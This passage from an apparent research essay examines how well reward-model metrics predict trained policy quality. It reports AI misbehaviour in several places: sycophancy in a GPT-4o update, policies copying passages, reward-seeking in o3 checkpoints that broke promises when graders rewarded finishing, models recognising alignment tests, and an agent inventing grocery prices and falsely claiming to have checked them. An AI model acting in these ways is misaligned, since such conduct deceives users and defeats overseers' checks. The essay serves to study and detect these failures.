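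An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This is evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models have the harder task of learning to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, where solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but couldn't produce a single one. They also proved that to separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin $\delta$, a policy needs to make right answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before, so an answer that was extremely unlikely can remain so.

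Their explicit models also had wider score gaps relative to the overall spread of scores. This should help policy-gradient training, but they did not train policies to test it.

### What β does to calibration

Implicit rewards are converted to a preference probability in the usual way, by applying $\sigma$ to the reward gap. In case 1, A's probability tripled and B's fell to 0.6 of its old value, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grew by a factor of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, this implies that 54% of people prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, the same change would imply 83%.

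After training, $\beta$ only scales the implicit reward. Changing it alters the calibration error but not what the policy writes, so calibration error measured at that stage can't reliably indicate the policy's quality.

During training, $\beta$ determines how much the policy must change to express a given preference. To express a 70% preference for A over B, the policy must multiply A's probability relative to B's by about 4,800 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2.3 if $\beta$ is 1. If training with a low $\beta$ stops before the policy has changed enough, the implicit reward is underconfident. Long training on single votes makes it overconfident, as it does with explicit reward models.

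Rescaling with any positive $\beta$ would still leave a calibration error of at least 0.48 on the paraphrases that the implicit models ranked correctly only 2% of the time. This is because the models gave the response they ranked higher a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair.

The studies that tracked win rates during DPO training tested whether accuracy, margins and loss predict the quality of the policy, but not whether calibration error or the Brier score does.

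## Whether the outcomes measured stand for aligned behaviour

Every correlation between a metric and policy quality depends on how the researchers measured quality. Malik and colleagues measured it as their trained policies' average performance on nine standard tests. A policy could do well on all nine and still flatter its users, or be honest only when there are signs that a grader will reward honesty.

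### Votes, tests and judges

| Outcome | Used by | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | Frick and colleagues | Mistakes that voters can't see, and harm to anyone else |
| A second reward model | Gao and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, Razin and colleagues | Any fault that both reward models share |
| Capability tests | Malik and colleagues, *R-Align* | Flattery, dishonesty and anything else without a checkable answer |
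| A language model's verdict | Xie and colleagues, *Personalized RewardBench* | Faults that the judge shares or fails to notice |

Voters on Chatbot Arena rarely check a citation or run code, but they notice length and formatting. When the site's operators adjusted its rankings for style in 2024, they found that length affected votes far more than headings, lists or bold text did.

Votes can also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become too eager to agree with users. OpenAI said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch checks tested for flattery.

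Language models used as judges also favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) reports that one model's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was asked to be brief or verbose. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 42% to 52%. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that policies trained with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary reward models gave. A judge that favours long answers can't distinguish these policies from better ones.

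Shared errors can reverse a comparison between reward models. Suppose a judge agrees with careful human readers on 80% of pairs. Reward model A agrees with the readers on 85%, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's, so it matches the judge on 71%. Reward model B agrees with the readers on only 80%, but half of its errors are also the judge's, so it matches the judge on 80% and appears better than A.

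*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) describes a judge missing a serious failure. The policies had to answer questions from supplied documents, and the reward used easily computed measures of word overlap in place of the criteria that language-model judges score. Many of the trained policies copied passages instead of answering. On biomedical questions with known answers, they averaged 21% accuracy, compared with 51% before training. Across twelve retrained policies, the correlation between copying and accuracy was −0.74 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.92 to −0.29).

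A judge that only checks whether an answer is faithful to the document would rate the copied text highly. One widely used judge also returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers, so its averages left out more of the copying models' answers.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, such as encainide and flecainide, in the hope of preventing deaths.

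The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared these two drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients who had already had fewer extra beats while taking a drug. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo (3.5%). Extra beats were linked to death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of extra beats didn't capture.

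In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Its central requirement is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Here $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the prognosis. This condition failed badly for the CAST drugs, which suppressed extra beats but raised the death rate.

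One trial can rarely establish that a surrogate passes. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues therefore proposed in 2000 combining many trials and measuring two associations. The association across patients shows whether patients with better surrogate values tend to have better true outcomes. The association across trials shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more. Judging a new drug by its effect on the surrogate requires the association across trials, and CAST shows the danger of inferring that from the association across patients.

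### Test pairs as patients, policies as trials

The comparison with preference models works as follows:

| Medicine | Preference models |
|---|---|
| A patient | A test pair |
| The patient's surrogate value | The response that the reward model prefers |
| The patient's true outcome | The response that is really better |
| The treatment | Training a policy with the reward model |
| One trial | One trained policy compared with its starting model |
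| Effect on the surrogate | Gain in the reward model's score |
| Effect on the true outcome | Gain in aligned behaviour |

Pairwise accuracy is like an association across patients in drug research, and each trained policy is like a separate trial. Adding test pairs makes the accuracy estimate more precise but adds no trials. Frick and colleagues had more than 16,000 test votes but only nine trained policies. A policy is riskier than a drug in one respect, because training adjusts it thousands of times to improve one measurement, which chemists don't usually do with a drug.

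Prentice's criterion can also be applied to reward models, where it requires that among responses to one prompt with the same score, those from the trained policy be as good as those from the starting model. Best-of-N always meets this requirement, however bad the reward model is, because it selects only by score. Its true reward can still fall if the highest-scoring responses are poor, but an evaluator can detect that by labelling enough high-scoring responses from the starting model. This may partly explain why held-out metrics have predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of policy training.

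Training can change features of responses that the score doesn't measure, because an update on one response also affects similar ones. An evaluator can check for this by asking careful readers to compare responses with equal scores from before and after training.

Most studies measure votes or test scores, which are themselves surrogates for aligned behaviour. If a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with votes across policies, and votes have a correlation of 0.6 with aligned behaviour, the correlation between the metric and aligned behaviour could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

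### Faults in the labels

Errors can enter before anyone trains a reward model. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, examined HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They kept a pair only if GPT-4 gave the same answer at least three times, whether or not that answer matched the original label. They also removed pairs with identical or empty responses and those in which the preferred response was toxic.

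A toxic response can be correctly labelled as preferred if the other response was worse. It is still a problem for DPO, because the policy learns to favour the toxic response.

Dropping the pairs on which GPT-4 splits two to two removes only some of the random labels. If GPT-4 has no real preference and answers at random, it splits evenly 37.5% of the time, and the other 62.5% of such pairs stay in the dataset with a random label. Asking the same model four times also can't reveal a bias that affects all four answers.

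Several reward models used in earlier alignment studies did worse than chance on parts of the cleaned test set. Liu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO using four reward models of about the same size, and scored the results with a reward model, where higher scores are better.

| Reward model | Accuracy, harmlessness | Policy's score, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness | Policy's score, helpfulness |
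|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | −8.9 | 25.4% | −8.6 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | −8.3 | 70.0% | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | −7.9 | 71.4% | −7.2 |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | −7.1 | 79.5% | −7.5 |

Accuracy predicted the exact order of the policies on harmlessness and swapped only the top two on helpfulness. This is encouraging, since few tests include a safety outcome, but four reward models are too few to show much. Shared errors may also have helped Starling-7B, because the cleaned labels came from GPT-4 and Starling's developers had trained it on GPT-4's rankings. Starling-34B, which Liu and colleagues recommend as an automatic evaluator, comes from the same family.

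### How a bias reaches the policy

Planting a known fault in the training data makes it possible to measure how much of the fault the trained policy learns. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (*Behavioral Canaries*, 2026) wanted to detect whether a company had trained on users' private documents. They put a rare marker in 1% of the documents and biased the feedback to favour an odd stylistic pattern, such as a string of emoji, whenever the marker was present.

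The reward models learned this preference. On two datasets, the marker raised their scores for responses with the pattern by 0.48 and 0.53 points. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log probability of the pattern by only about 0.08 and 0.12, which makes the pattern roughly 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues divide the policy's shift by the reward model's and conclude that about 17% to 23% of the bias reached the policy.

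That percentage isn't a general rate of transmission, because it is a change in log probability divided by a difference in reward. Doubling both the reward model's scores and the KL penalty would leave the best policy unchanged but halve the ratio. There was also a lot of variation around the average. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues set a threshold that 10% of unaffected policies exceeded. Of the affected policies, 67% exceeded it, and the rest looked like the unaffected ones. The bias had almost no effect on the usual quality scores, which measured overlap with reference answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed it.

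Other faults grow during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this growth with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, and the new average of the trait is the old policy's average of $\omega s$. The change in the trait is therefore

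$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose 40% of a policy's responses flatter the user, and a grader passes 60% of these but only 40% of the others. An update that makes passed responses 5.2% more likely and failed ones 4.8% less likely raises the share of flattering responses to about 40.5%. Hundreds of such updates can change the policy a great deal. If only 1% of responses were flattering at the start, a similar update would raise that share to 1.02%. This may help explain why so little of the planted bias reached the policy, since policies seldom write odd strings of emoji unprompted.

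This can happen even when the grader is right. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured flattery by how much a wrong suggestion moved the model towards that answer. When the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong one. A suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so copying it was probably easier for such a small model than learning the arithmetic.

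This grader would have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. The fault came from the training prompts, so no test of the grader alone could have found it. Checking whether the policy's responses that followed the suggestion earned more reward than the others could have given an evaluator a warning, but the evaluator would have had to think of that trait in advance. The same is true when using the Price equation. Its exact form also requires the updated policy, so it is more useful for explaining a change than for forecasting one.

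### Policies that learn to please their grader

A policy might work out what its grader scores highly and do that, whether or not its developers would approve. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this trait reward-seeking. It could raise reward in almost every training task.

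Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward through behaviour that its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by hardcoding the expected test results, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model is seeking reward, but it behaves exactly as the developers wanted.

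To tell such a model from an honest one, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If the model follows its developers, the first copy should be honest and the second should finish the task at all costs. If it seeks reward, the copies should do the opposite.

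In early trials, describing only the grader's preference did not work because models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. Describing a grader and another authority with conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. The researchers also trained models to please users, developers or graders, and the method correctly identified which group each model was trained to please.

Researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which had received no safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to finish.

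| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was therefore honest mostly when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. During training, the model also became more likely to side with the grader on neutral choices of coding style, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

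These results come from a single training run, and the models had to absorb false beliefs that may have affected them in other ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This kind of training evidently does not always produce reward-seeking.

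The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about the grader can earn reward in many more tasks than a trick that works in only one. In its toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Such arguments could be tested with the mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

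### Could held-out pairs reveal it?

The best argument that validation metrics could predict aligned behaviour starts from the grader's mistakes. When a grader rewards the wrong response, training pushes the policy away from what its developers want and rewards it for learning what the grader prefers instead. Højmark and colleagues found that training a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit its tests raised the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Test pairs that set a good response against one designed to fool the grader could show how much there is to exploit. If a reward model passes a demanding set of such pairs, a policy has less to gain by following the grader's preferences where they conflict with what the developers want.

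The argument against is stronger. A metric on held-out pairs measures the reward model, but reward-seeking is a property of the policy. If the graders stayed the same throughout the o3 run, any metric of their quality had the same value at the early and late checkpoints, yet the gap in promise-breaking grew from 16 points to 78. Even a perfect grader can't distinguish a policy that aims to be helpful from one that aims for a high score, because both would give the same responses and earn the same reward.

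Testing the policy's behaviour is necessary but may not be enough. According to OpenAI, models' awareness that they are being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. More hopefully, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. A reward-seeking policy could produce many of the same gains by recognising the tests. Reward-seeking less easily explains why the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure, but changing the policy's beliefs about its grader would test for it more directly.

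Pairs could still be useful in that check. An evaluator could give two copies of a policy opposite beliefs about the grader and compare how likely each copy is to write each pair's honest and dishonest responses. A large difference between the copies would be evidence of reward-seeking. The test would not require scores from the reward model.

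## What an evaluation of a preference model should report

A published accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret if readers don't know which policy generated the test responses or how the developer will use the scores. Medical journals faced the same problem with studies of diagnostic tests and introduced checklists of what researchers must report.

### Checklists in medicine

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) lists 30 items that studies of diagnostic accuracy should report. Researchers should state the test's intended use, because sensitivity and specificity change with the setting and the patients. A test tried only on sick patients and healthy volunteers may do much worse in a clinic. Similarly, a reward model tested on pairs of responses from a strong and a weak language model may do worse on pairs from a single policy. Researchers should also say whether they chose the cutoff before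 or after seeing the results, and state a hypothesis, since without one it is easy to interpret the results too generously. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) adds or changes 18 items for AI-based tests.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a reporting checklist for models that predict a patient's outcome. Researchers who follow it give a reason for every performance measure, report confidence intervals for important subgroups, describe any differences between the development and test data, and link to the study protocol or state that none exists. Collins and colleagues warn that poor reporting can hide flaws that later harm patients.

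Neither checklist prescribes particular measures, but Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of predicted probabilities for each outcome. They also say that any measure should be a proper score, and that it should either describe statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Only 17 of the 32 measures they consider meet both conditions. F1, which is common in machine learning, meets neither.

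They illustrate the danger with ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model whose predicted probabilities were too low. Correcting them improved every strictly proper measure but worsened F1 and classification accuracy at the 10% threshold. The corrected model detected more cancers but also raised more false alarms, which accuracy weights as heavily as missed cancers.

Checklists alone have had modest effects. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies included only about 1.4 more items after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003. *Radiology* later made STARD mandatory, and *Has the quality of reporting improved* found that the share of its articles stating objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% in 2015 to 59% in 2019. That comparison covers only 66 articles, and reporting might have improved without the requirement. Still, a checklist for reward models would probably change little unless conferences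 or leaderboards enforced it.

### Consistency, quality and value

In his 1993 essay *What Is a Good Forecast?*, Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness. A forecast has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision.

A forecast's usefulness doesn't depend only on its accuracy. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but gives no new information. A forecast that puts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet may be very useful to someone writing a public warning. Similarly, a reward model's ability to separate sensible answers from gibberish, even if perfect, adds nothing if the policy never writes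 gibberish.

Murphy also warned that value may not rise steadily with quality if one ignores that quality has several aspects. For example, Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy under PPO.

A reward model has no private judgement to compare with its score, so the nearest equivalent to consistency is that developers should evaluate the same scores they use. *WildReward*, for instance, reports calibration error after correcting the probabilities, which is little help to someone who trains on the raw scores.

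Medicine provides another reason to measure value separately. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a prediction model can have good discrimination or calibration after doctors start using it and still harm patients. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may do badly because they went untreated, and the predictions will look accurate.

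### What current evaluations disclose

Recent evaluations of reward models each cover part of what a developer needs. The RewardBench 2 leaderboard ranks models by their scores in six domains. The accompanying paper by Malik and colleagues also compares trained policies, but Thies and colleagues had to calculate the leaderboard models' calibration themselves. *RewardUQ* covers calibration in detail but leaves out policy training. *Personalized RewardBench* gives confidence intervals only for each reward model's accuracy.

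AI labs' reports on new models mostly evaluate the finished policy. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was unusually specific about what had changed in the reward, but the company published it only after withdrawing the update.

In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter agent, Huawei Cloud's post-training team argues that standard measures such as accuracy can hide the errors that matter most in GRPO-style training, which computes each response's advantage by standardising rewards within its group. The team therefore scores a reward model on five dimensions.

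To see how they behave, suppose only one of four responses deserves a reward, but the reward model passes two.

| Dimension | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Accuracy on simple and difficult criteria, combined so that one can't hide the other | 3 of 4 judgements right |
| Ranking | Kendall's rank correlation within each group, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.79 |
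| Direction | How often advantages have the right sign | 0.80, with equal weight on both kinds of error |
| Magnitude | How closely the advantages match the true ones | 0.15 |
| Repeatability | Whether scoring the same response again gives the same result | 1, if it does |

Magnitude falls furthest because the undeserved pass also shrinks the advantage of the deserving response, from 1.73 to 1. In fact, magnitude is a correlation in disguise. Predicted and true advantages both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within a group, so their average squared difference is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. The score is one minus this difference, or

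$$\text{magnitude} = \max(0,\ 2\rho - 1)$$

If errors were normally distributed, a reward model with 67% pairwise accuracy would have a correlation of 0.5 and a magnitude score of zero.

A reward model whose scores barely differ can still get full marks for ranking, direction and magnitude, because the profile divides by the standard deviation. Repeatability doesn't reveal the problem either, because it compares random variation with the full range from 0 to 1. Random variation of 0.01 gives a repeatability score of 0.9996, even if the real gaps between responses are only 0.0005. This matters less for the Huawei team, which used rewards of 0 or 1.

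The overall score is a weighted sum, and a reward model must also reach a minimum on every dimension, which is a sensible safeguard. However, the definition of the profile omits the weights and minimums, and it does not compare policies trained with high- and low-scoring reward models. The trained agent's pass rate on a difficult benchmark rose from 9% to 37%, but so much else changed in training that this is weak evidence about whether the profile is useful.

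*AgentOmnia* also describes what the team found when it inspected suspicious high-reward attempts. In one, the agent invented grocery prices and falsely claimed to have checked the total. Publishing examples like this takes little effort and can alert other developers to errors that no average would show.

### What to report for each use

The following scheme lists the minimum that a developer would need for each use.

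| Use | Metrics | Responses to test |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | True quality of the selected response at each N up to the planned one; pairwise accuracy within prompts | At least N per prompt, from the policy the developer will sample |
| Policy gradient | Pairwise accuracy within prompts; reward variance; sensitivity and specificity for pass/fail graders; the reward model's base model | The starting policy's responses, then those of later checkpoints |
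| Fixed threshold | Calibration plot; sensitivity and specificity; net benefit over a range of thresholds chosen in advance | Responses that would reach the filter in ordinary use, in their natural mix of good and bad |
| Direct preference training | Win rate and KL divergence at each checkpoint; accuracy on unfamiliar datasets if the implicit reward will label new responses | Fresh responses from each checkpoint |

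Evaluators should report a 95% confidence interval for every result, calculated by resampling whole prompts instead of pairs. Sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts make 60,000 pairs. Treating these pairs as independent gives a margin of error of only 0.4 percentage points for an accuracy of 70%. If accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the real margin is about 1.8 points.

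Evaluators should also report each metric for the weakest domain. The Joint Working Group warns that pooled results can hide variations in performance and favour the most common conditions, but also that each subset must be large enough to trust. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to understate the model's true performance in that domain. If a reward model has a true accuracy of 75% in each of six domains and the evaluator tests 100 independent pairs per domain, the lowest score will average about 69.5%. Retesting the apparent weakest domain on new prompts removes this bias.

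The evidence for these recommendations varies a lot.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Accuracy for best-of-N | Experiments, mostly with correlations above 0.6 |
| Quality at the planned N | Reasoning: it measures the intended use directly |
| Accuracy for policy gradient | Experiments with mixed results |
| Reward variance | A proof about learning time, and small experiments |
| Naming the base model | One experiment, with three reward models from outside the policy's lineage |
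| Measuring again during training | Reasoning, and indirect evidence that graders miss more errors by stronger models |
| Calibration and net benefit at a threshold | Decision theory and analogy with medicine; one experiment on when to stop searching |
| Win rate instead of implicit-reward accuracy | Experiments with several models and training losses |
| Weakest domain | One exploratory result from nine policies, and analogy with meteorology |

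### An invented reward model

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 500 prompts, 100 of them about coding, with a policy that answers correctly half the time. The developer also trains a policy with DPO on pairs that the reward model labelled. The figures below are invented, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Use and metric | All prompts | Coding, the weakest domain |
|---|---|---|
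| Best-of-16: change in share of correct answers | +14 points (+10 to +18) | −3 points (−11 to +5) |
| Policy gradient: accuracy on the starting policy's responses | 71% (69% to 73%) | 58% (54% to 62%) |
| Policy gradient: accuracy after a pilot run | 63% (61% to 65%) | 51% (47% to 55%) |
| Policy gradient: reward variance within prompts, as a share of total variance | 0.40 (0.37 to 0.43) | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |
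| Filter with a 75% threshold: net benefit | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.25) | −0.08 (−0.24 to 0.09) |
| DPO: win rate against the starting policy, a quarter of the way through | 58% (54% to 62%) | 46% (36% to 56%) |
| DPO: win rate at the end | 51% (47% to 55%) | 39% (29% to 49%) |

The filter selects responses for fine-tuning, and its threshold is set on the assumption that keeping a wrong answer does three times as much harm as keeping a right one does good. Out of 1,000 responses, it keeps 350 correct and 50 incorrect ones, for a net benefit of 0.350 − 3 × 0.050 = 0.20. Among 200 coding responses, it keeps 60 correct and 25 incorrect ones, for a net benefit of (60 − 3 × 25)/200 = −0.075.

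A leaderboard would show only the 71%. From the full table, the developer can decide to use best-of-16 for most prompts, leave code out of the filtered data until there are more labels, and stop DPO early. The fall in accuracy after the pilot run is a reason to check the policy often during a longer run.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Most studies that compare metrics with trained policies use too few reward models and training runs. A better study would use many reward models of the kind developers choose among, and would measure the trained policies' flattery and honesty as well as their capability.

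When the number of training runs is fixed, it is usually better to test more reward models than to repeat runs with the same one. Suppose policy quality has a standard deviation of 2 points between reward models and 2 points between repeated runs with the same reward model. A researcher has enough compute for 60 runs and is testing a metric whose true correlation with quality is 0.8.

| Design | Expected correlation | Typical 95% interval | Interval after correcting for run-to-run noise |
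|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reward models, 3 runs each | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.42 to 1 |
| 60 reward models, 1 run each | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.72 | 0.51 to 1 |

The correction requires an estimate of the noise, so the researcher should repeat the runs for at least some of the reward models. If training extra reward models takes a lot of compute, the first design may be the better choice.

Selection regret also requires repeated runs, because a single run per reward model tends to overstate it. If five reward models are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five policies will score about 2.3 points above the mean on average. Any metric will then appear to have a regret of about 2.3 points, although its true regret is zero. To avoid this, researchers can use one set of runs to find the best reward model and another to measure how far the metric's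 choice falls short of it. This may slightly understate the regret, because the reward model that does best in the first set is sometimes not the best one.

To get an interval for the regret, researchers can average it over many random sets of, say, five candidates, then repeat the calculation on resampled reward models. Reward models that share a base model should be resampled as a group because they aren't independent. Applying the same procedure to random choice and to plain pairwise accuracy shows whether a new metric improves on either.

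Before training begins, researchers should also publish the main metric, the test prompts, the outcome they will measure and the rule for choosing checkpoints. Van Calster and colleagues recommend setting a protocol in advance to prevent what they call "performance hacking". Exploratory analysis is still useful if researchers label it and confirm the result on new reward models. Frick and colleagues' finding about weak categories, for example, is worth testing this way.

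### Cheaper substitutes for full training

Best-of-N curves are the cheapest option. An evaluator doesn't need new samples for every N. If $q_i$ is the true quality of the response with the $i$th lowest reward out of $n$, the expected quality of best-of-$k$ is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,q_i$$

With 64 responses and $k=16$, the top response gets 25% of the weight and the next gets 19%. At $k=64$ the estimate depends on a single response per prompt, so it helps to sample several times as many responses as the planned N. Best-of-N curves are excellent for judging best-of-N sampling but risky as a substitute for policy training, as the results with Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models show.

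Short pilot runs change the policy, so they can reveal problems that selection can't. But they favour reward models that produce quick gains, even if those gains later level off, as they did with Razin and colleagues' proxies. Pilots can also end before the damage starts, as a 100-step pilot of Tang's customer-service agent would have. A pilot is therefore more useful for rejecting a reward model than for approving one.

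Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, published in September, propose predicting the policy without training it. The method requires several policies $\pi_k$ that developers have already trained from the same starting model on other rewards. It uses the same formula for the best policy under a KL penalty as DPO does. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, that formula implies that its best policy multiplies together the changes that the old policies made:

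$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

Suppose one existing policy doubled a response's probability and another halved it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the predicted policy multiplies the response's probability by $2^{0.7}\times 0.5^{0.3}$, or 1.32, before rescaling. The developer finds the weights by scoring a small set of responses with the new reward model and regressing the scores on the existing policies' log probability changes. In practice, the method combines the policies one token at a time, which is an approximation.

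Hamidieh and colleagues tested this mainly on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When they trained policies to balance correct mathematics against length, the predictions were within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy and 15 tokens of their average length. The best single existing policy could be off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

A harder test used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the trained policy's gain in reward, and was closer to that policy than a second training run with the same reward model was. This is impressive, but reward models from one family probably have a lot in common, and the prediction recovered less of the gain when it used policies trained on reward models from other groups.

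The method includes a coverage score, which is the share of variation in held-out reward scores that the existing policies can explain. A low score is a warning that the prediction may fail. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. By this definition, 3 of 23 predictions with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with poor coverage. No single cutoff works everywhere, however. For one group of reward models, coverage was near zero but the predictions still recovered more than half of the gain.

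The method is useful for choosing a reward model mainly because it gives the developer a policy to sample from, so people can judge the policy's responses before the developer pays for a training run. But it would probably miss the most important failures. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may exploit rare, high-scoring responses that were absent from the sample used to fit the weights, and they have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects.

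### Objections

Leaderboards need a single number to sort by, so a table like the invented one above is hard to rank. A leaderboard could have one sortable column for each use, with a fixed policy and a stated N or training method. It shouldn't average the columns, because a reward model that scores 0.95 on four measures and 0.20 on the fifth has the same average as one that scores 0.80 on all five, though the low score may rule the first model out. Minimums like *AgentOmnia*'s solve this problem if the leaderboard publishes them.

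On-policy measurement costs more than downloading a fixed benchmark, but generating the responses is rarely the main expense. A training run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses per step produces 512,000 responses, while sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts is only 8,000. Human labels cost more, and developers can economise on them when comparing two reward models. If both models prefer the same response in a pair, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and labels for those 200 favour model A on 120 and model B on 80. A's accuracy is then 4 percentage points higher, and the developer has saved 800 labels. (This doesn't reveal either model's accuracy, only the gap.)

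The experimental evidence for on-policy pairs is also weaker than the theoretical argument for them. Wen and colleagues found that on-policy pairs had a small advantage with PPO and none with best-of-N. A developer on a tight budget could reasonably start with an existing benchmark and use on-policy labels only for the last few candidates.

The objection that published metrics become targets is harder to answer. Developers can reduce calibration error by rescaling the scores and raise reward variance by adding noise, without improving the policy. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misstate probabilities, but it doesn't prevent developers from training on the test pairs. It helps to use private prompts that change regularly and fresh responses from a policy that the reward model's developers haven't seen. Someone should also train a few policies with high-scoring reward models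 each year to check whether the metrics still predict policy quality now that developers are optimising for them.
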